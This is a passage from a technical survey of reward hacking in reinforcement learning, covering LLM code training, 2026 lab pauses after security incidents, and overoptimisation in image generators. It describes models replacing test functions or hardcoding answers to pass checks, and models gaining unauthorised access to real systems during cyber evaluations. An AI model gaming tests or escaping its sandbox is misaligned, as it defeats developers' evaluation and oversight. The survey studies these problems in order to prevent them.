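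The average error makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is. For the set-up with a low learning rate, both the simulator and the real runs had an error of exactly zero. The researchers recorded the last step as the onset if hacking never reached the threshold, as probably happened in those runs. Without this set-up, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%.

The simulator's most practical use was comparing different orders of the same prompts. The researchers designed several orders that they expected to delay hacking and chose the four that looked best in simulation. In real runs, these four delayed hacking by 96.6%. The results do not include real runs of the rejected orders, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from selecting orders with the simulator and how much from the researchers' designs.

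The fitted β values also indicate which prompts are most likely to spread hacking to others. The three highest-ranked prompts in one set of tasks had produced crude shortcuts, such as a program that returned fixed answers for a few inputs and 0 for everything else. A developer looking for environments to repair could inspect the highest-ranked prompts first.

*SimHack* uses less compute than running every candidate plan, but only if there are enough plans to compare. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours, and one 4B run took about 49. The simulator also needed 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 prompts to estimate the 4B model's initial behaviour, which is about a million rollouts, the same number that 4,000 ordinary training steps would generate.

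The evidence also covers a narrow range of cases. All 325 runs used LeetCode problems from one pool and one of two known loopholes. The loophole was replacing the test function in all but 20 runs, which instead used writing code that works only on the examples in the prompt. The simulator learns from labelled hacks and assumes that the new run draws on the same prompts, so it cannot predict unlabelled exploits or hacking on new tasks. A developer who uses it to plan a run still needs to monitor that run for other exploits.

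### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused reinforcement learning

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning after security incidents, not because evaluation scores had started to fall.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI also found that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety rules. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links the break-in and the finding about Astra to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

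OpenAI said in August that all training and evaluation involving Astra or cybersecurity had to meet its strictest security standard, and that many jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to systems that met the standard. The standard includes stronger isolation for untrusted code and tighter network restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. Fortune (2026) describes a new monitoring system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

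On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the environments, designed to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until a manual review, and others until the classifier was updated.

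The incidents may still be connected to reward hacking. Anthropic suspects that faulty training environments contributed to its own incidents, but it published this explanation before finishing its investigation. The two companies' conditions for resuming mainly concern containment and monitoring, so a run that meets them all could still lead to overoptimisation.

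## Reward hacking in the training of image generators

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train image generators, usually with scores for beauty, for how well an image matches its prompt, or for predicted human preference. As these scores rise, colours may become garish, objects may merge, and different prompts may start to produce nearly the same picture.

### How an image model becomes a policy

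A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in steps. At each step, a network estimates the remaining noise, and the sampler uses this estimate to remove a little of it. The sampler usually adds a little fresh noise too, so the same starting noise can lead to different images.

Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, learn a straight path between an image and noise. If a pixel is 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise, it is 0.2 halfway along the path, and its velocity from image to noise is −1.2. The network learns to predict this velocity, and the sampler follows it backwards from noise to image.

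Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, cleaner image. Only the finished image gets a score, and most algorithms credit that score equally to every step.

GRPO needs randomness to compare different images for the same prompt, but a flow model's only randomness is its starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise at every step and correcting the velocity to keep the distribution of partly denoised images the same. Each step then draws the next image from a normal distribution, so GRPO can calculate that image's probability. Training with 10 denoising steps per image instead of 40 was more than four times as fast and reached the same reward.

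The KL divergence for one step also has a simple formula:

KL = (distance between the two models' predicted means)² / (2 · variance of the added noise)

*Flow-DPPO* (2026) writes the usual KL penalty as a sum over the denoising steps. This sum measures drift along the whole path from noise to image, which is at least as large as the drift in the finished images. The sum also depends on the sampler. By Liu's formula, the same change in velocity halfway through denoising adds about 32 times as much divergence at a noise setting of 0.1 as at 0.7. Developers therefore cannot compare KL divergences between image runs with different noise settings, or between image and language models.

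### Common rewards and visible signs of hacking

Many image rewards use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIPScore measures how well an image fits its prompt, and a small network computes the widely used LAION aesthetic score from CLIP's features. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward predict which images people will prefer.

Other rewards follow fixed rules. In *Flow-GRPO*, the reward for the number of objects is

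1 − |number in the image − number requested| / number requested

A picture with three giraffes instead of the requested four scores 0.75, but a blurred picture scores 1 if the detector still finds four.

The signs of hacking depend partly on the reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, which produces images token by token instead of by denoising. When HPS was the reward, the model's images became vivid and oversaturated. Using an object detector or a text-match judge as the reward produced simple scenes with the requested object in the centre. Every reward led to structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

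Rewards for legible text can also damage the rest of the picture. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *GARDO* that a policy trained on text accuracy without a KL penalty produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. In their survey, Wang and colleagues also report gigantic lettering, grid patterns and, in video, motionless clips.

Loss of diversity is harder to notice because each picture may look good on its own. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, quality scores did not fall, but the images converged on one style. Different starting noise gave nearly identical results for the same prompt.

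### Tracking scores outside the reward

The usual test for hacking is to train on one reward and track others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a model on its CLIP score alone and recorded three other scores. ICT, like CLIP, measures how well an image matches its text, while HPS and HP predict human preference. The table shows changes from the original model.

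| Training step | CLIP (the reward) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would keep almost half of the CLIP gain with almost no loss in the preference scores, but a developer who tracked only ICT would have seen no reason to stop.

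Researchers have used this kind of test since the early experiments. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the policy-gradient method DDPO, used it to train a model on ImageReward and evaluated the model with the aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward calculations, although the paper describes the overoptimisation as not severe. DDPO outperformed DPOK, another early method, even though only DPOK used a KL penalty. Early results for the aesthetic reward need careful interpretation because *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a bug in DDPO's original version of that reward. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) extended the test by training on three rewards and reserving ImageReward for evaluation.

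The scores used for tracking can miss the same flaws as the reward does. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which both images were for the same prompt but only one had visible artefacts. They measured how often each score was higher for the clean image, counting a tie as half.

| Score | Accuracy on artefact pairs |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 51% |
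| HPS | 53% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

Guessing would achieve 50%, so a developer who tracked only the first three scores could easily miss distorted objects. To address this, the researchers built ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 images. Training on HPS alone raised realism on the WISE benchmark from the original model's 0.36 to 0.45. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.58, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Since realism improved even with HPS alone, artefacts indicate a flaw in the reward but do not prove that the images are worse overall than before training.

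Diversity needs to be measured separately. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) does this by averaging LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look, over pairs of images. A low average over images for the same prompt reveals a policy that keeps repeating one picture, and a low average over all images can reveal a single style across prompts. Neither average measures quality, since distorted images can also differ from one another.

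### Seven methods at the same aesthetic score

Scores from two methods are hard to compare if one has pushed the training reward further. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until each reached an aesthetic score near 6.0. They then compared the results on twelve other measures, four of which appear in the table. FID measures how much two sets of images differ, so a lower score means the sets are more alike. The paper gives no FID for the original model, so that model's images were probably the reference set. Higher is better for the other measures.

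| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIP | FID | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.51 | 0.916 | 0.243 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 0.239 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 0.242 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 0.829 | 0.240 | 72.4 | 0.640 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 0.965 | 0.241 | 53.3 | 0.647 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 0.723 | 0.244 | 74.3 | 0.548 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 0.232 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
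| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 0.244 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

Images with the same aesthetic score can be very different. SGPO, the researchers' own method, ranked first or second on all twelve measures. TDPO's gain in aesthetic score was about 23% larger than SGPO's, so the two were not exactly matched, which probably made TDPO look somewhat worse. DPOK is a fairer comparison because it ended at almost the same score as SGPO, and SGPO did better than DPOK on every measure.

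TDPO, which was designed to reduce overoptimisation, did worst on all four measures in the table. Its PickScore was still slightly above the original model's (21.31 compared with 21.29), so checking PickScore alone would not have revealed a problem.

SGPO changes the reward from stage to stage as the model generates an image. It finds the boundaries between stages from the amount of noise left and how quickly the match between the prompt and the predicted final image is changing.

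1. In the early stage, the image is mostly noise and each step has little connection with the final score. The reward is the distance from the starting noise.
2. In the middle stage, the layout forms. The reward is the aesthetic score plus a term that encourages large changes when they improve the match with the prompt and discourages them when they do not.
3. In the late stage, mainly details remain. The reward is for staying close to the original model's image for the same prompt.

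The last stage is meant to stop the policy from exaggerating small details to raise the aesthetic model's score. When Yan and colleagues pushed the aesthetic score further, the other scores held up well while the aesthetic score was below about 7, but declined slightly late in training. The researchers consider some overoptimisation inevitable, so a developer using SGPO still has to choose a checkpoint.

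### Why one stopping point may not suit every prompt

Early stopping is common in image training, partly because anyone can recognise a collapse by looking through a few dozen pictures. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* took its example images for two competing methods from the last checkpoint before significant collapse. This was fairer to those methods than using their final checkpoints, but someone had to judge when collapse became significant.

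Ba and colleagues object that early stopping leaves the causes of hacking in place. One cause, they argue, is that different prompts have different attainable rewards. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores and the highest score varied considerably. Many training methods nevertheless minimise

loss = C − weighted sum of the rewards

with the same constant C for every prompt. The value of C does not affect the gradient. The difficulty is that the loss still favours higher scores for a prompt whose images can no longer genuinely improve.

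Suppose the images for one prompt are best after 200 training steps and those for another are best after 600. A checkpoint from step 400 is too late for the first prompt and too early for the second. An average score over many prompts can hide this, because gains on some prompts offset losses on others.

GRPO avoids part of the problem by comparing only images for the same prompt. But it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a group with scores between 0.90 and 0.91 can produce advantages as large as one with scores between 0.4 and 0.8. When images already score about as high as a prompt allows, the policy may therefore learn from meaningless differences. In text-rendering training by He and colleagues, removing this division raised the preference score HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and lowered text accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. HPSv3 was still well below the original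 model's 9.70.

The remedy from Ba and colleagues gives each prompt its own target:

1. Before training, the model generates 50 images per prompt, and several reward models score them.
2. The developer keeps every image for which no other image scores at least as high on all rewards and higher on one. These images form the prompt's *Pareto front*.
3. During training, an algorithm matches new images that fall short of the front with images on it, keeping the total squared distance between their scores small. The model then learns to reduce that distance.
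4. At fixed intervals, GPT-4o looks for early signs of collapse. If it finds them, the developer drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Once only the strongest rewards remain, better images found during training replace the fixed front as targets.

The matching in the third step is called *optimal transport*. Suppose the front has two images, with scores of (0.6, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.6) on two rewards, and the policy produces images with scores of (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5). Matching the images in the order listed gives a total squared distance of 0.07, while swapping the pairs gives 0.13, so the algorithm favours the first matching. The targets are scores that the original model has already reached for the prompt, which limits how far the policy is pushed at this stage.

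On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 48.0% of the final images beat the original model's on both of the strongest rewards, ICT and HP. The best alternative, training on HP alone, achieved 36.2%. The 36.2% is doubtful because, in the same table, HP training improved ICT on 52.5% of images and HP on 90.3%. At least 42.7% must then have improved on both, unless ties were counted differently, so the real lead may be closer to five points. On all four rewards together, 17.1% of the final images beat the original model's, compared with 13.7% for HP training.

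Ten human annotators preferred the new method's images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons, to those from a weighted mix of four rewards in 80%, and to those from HP training in 61%. Ba and colleagues used the best checkpoint for each alternative, so these results are some evidence against relying on checkpoint selection alone. But they did not test a separate stopping point for each prompt, so their experiment does not measure how much worse the images are when all prompts share one.

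The method also includes a form of early stopping, in which an alarm from GPT-4o returns the run to an earlier checkpoint. Adding these checks to the fixed fronts raised the share of images that improved on both strong rewards from 34.1% to 38.5% and lowered the share that got worse on all four from 7.2% to 4.3%. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and each check cost about 1.5 cents.

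### KL penalties in image training

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty. The original model had a DeQA quality score of 4.07 and an ImageReward of 0.87.

| Training reward | Task score before | KL penalty | Task score after | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and positions (GenEval) | 0.63 | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects and positions (GenEval) | 0.63 | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
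| Text rendering | 0.59 | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the two rule-based rewards, the penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered the task score. With PickScore, its main benefit was preventing the collapse into one style. The penalised runs took longer, and some prompts still led to reward hacking.

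Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. In Gao's language-model experiment, by contrast, the penalty gave no more gold reward than an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence. One possible reason for the difference is that many images satisfy a rule about objects equally well, and the penalty favours those the original model was likely to produce, which are usually clean. However, the scores in the table do not settle the question, because the unpenalised policy may have reached 0.95 with better quality and then deteriorated. If so, stopping at that point would have avoided some of the loss in quality.

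The training algorithm may also matter. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect if every update uses images from the current policy.

The extra training time is substantial. In the experiments by He and colleagues, an ordinary penalty held the GenEval score to 0.81 after 2,000 steps, compared with 0.95 without one. Their method, GARDO, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look least trustworthy. It measures this as

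uncertainty = share of the batch beaten on the training reward − average share beaten on two other rewards

An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO also resets the reference policy from time to time and gives more weight to good images that differ from others in their group. The results after 2,000 steps of GenEval training were:

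| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

With GARDO, the model learned the task as well as it did without a penalty and kept far more of its original quality, though HPSv3 still fell slightly. Longer training again lowered HPSv3. In the text-rendering run, it fell from 9.75 to 9.51 between steps 600 and 1,400, while accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96. GARDO uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward to help choose which images to penalise, so they are not fully independent tests of the method, and HPSv3 is a better one.

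### Several rewards and particular denoising steps

Training on several rewards at once makes it harder to raise one by degrading what the others measure, but it does not help with faults that none of them detects. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, training became more stable, but the oversaturated colours and structural errors remained. Reward-model ensembles for language models have the same weakness when their members share errors.

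Extra rewards can also slow learning. When He and colleagues gave text accuracy a weight of 0.8 and the aesthetic score and ImageReward 0.1 each, text accuracy improved much more slowly than with GARDO. Adding a weak reward can also be worse than using one strong reward. In experiments by Ba and colleagues, weighted mixtures of four rewards improved both strong scores, ICT and HP, on only 26–30% of images, a smaller share than training on HP alone did. The mixtures included CLIP and HPS, which predicted human preferences correctly in 60% and 73% of cases, compared with 88% for both ICT and HP.

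A newer approach, used in SGPO, is to change the reward at particular denoising steps. Yan and colleagues tested the parts of SGPO separately, with PickScore as the reward. Training reached a PickScore of 22.2 in 10.4 hours without SGPO, 9.0 hours with only the middle-stage reward, and 6.6 hours with all three stages. Adding the late-stage reward to the other two raised the CLIP score from 0.241 to 0.244, so it only slightly improved how well images matched their prompts.

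The same team's *PAST* (2026) strengthens the KL penalty as the image becomes cleaner. It also stops denoising an image once it looks clean and matches its prompt, which saves computation. Both methods assume that optimising the last steps is especially risky. However, Ba and colleagues got good results when they updated only the last two denoising steps to save memory. No experiment has directly compared the two approaches, so it is unclear how much hacking comes from the late steps.

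### What carries over from language models

The basic pattern is the same in both fields, and both require keeping some scores out of training. Resetting the reference policy looks useful in GARDO, but He and colleagues tested it together with the selective penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

None of these studies fits Gao's formulas to an image model, so a developer cannot assume that gold reward follows the same curve. They also do not test whether MOP or energy loss can detect hacking in images. TRACE has no direct equivalent for diffusion models, because they generate no reasoning text to cut short.

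Ba and colleagues report how often GPT-4o agreed with experts, but not how often it raised false alarms in runs without reward hacking. Each false alarm would remove a useful reward and discard some training.
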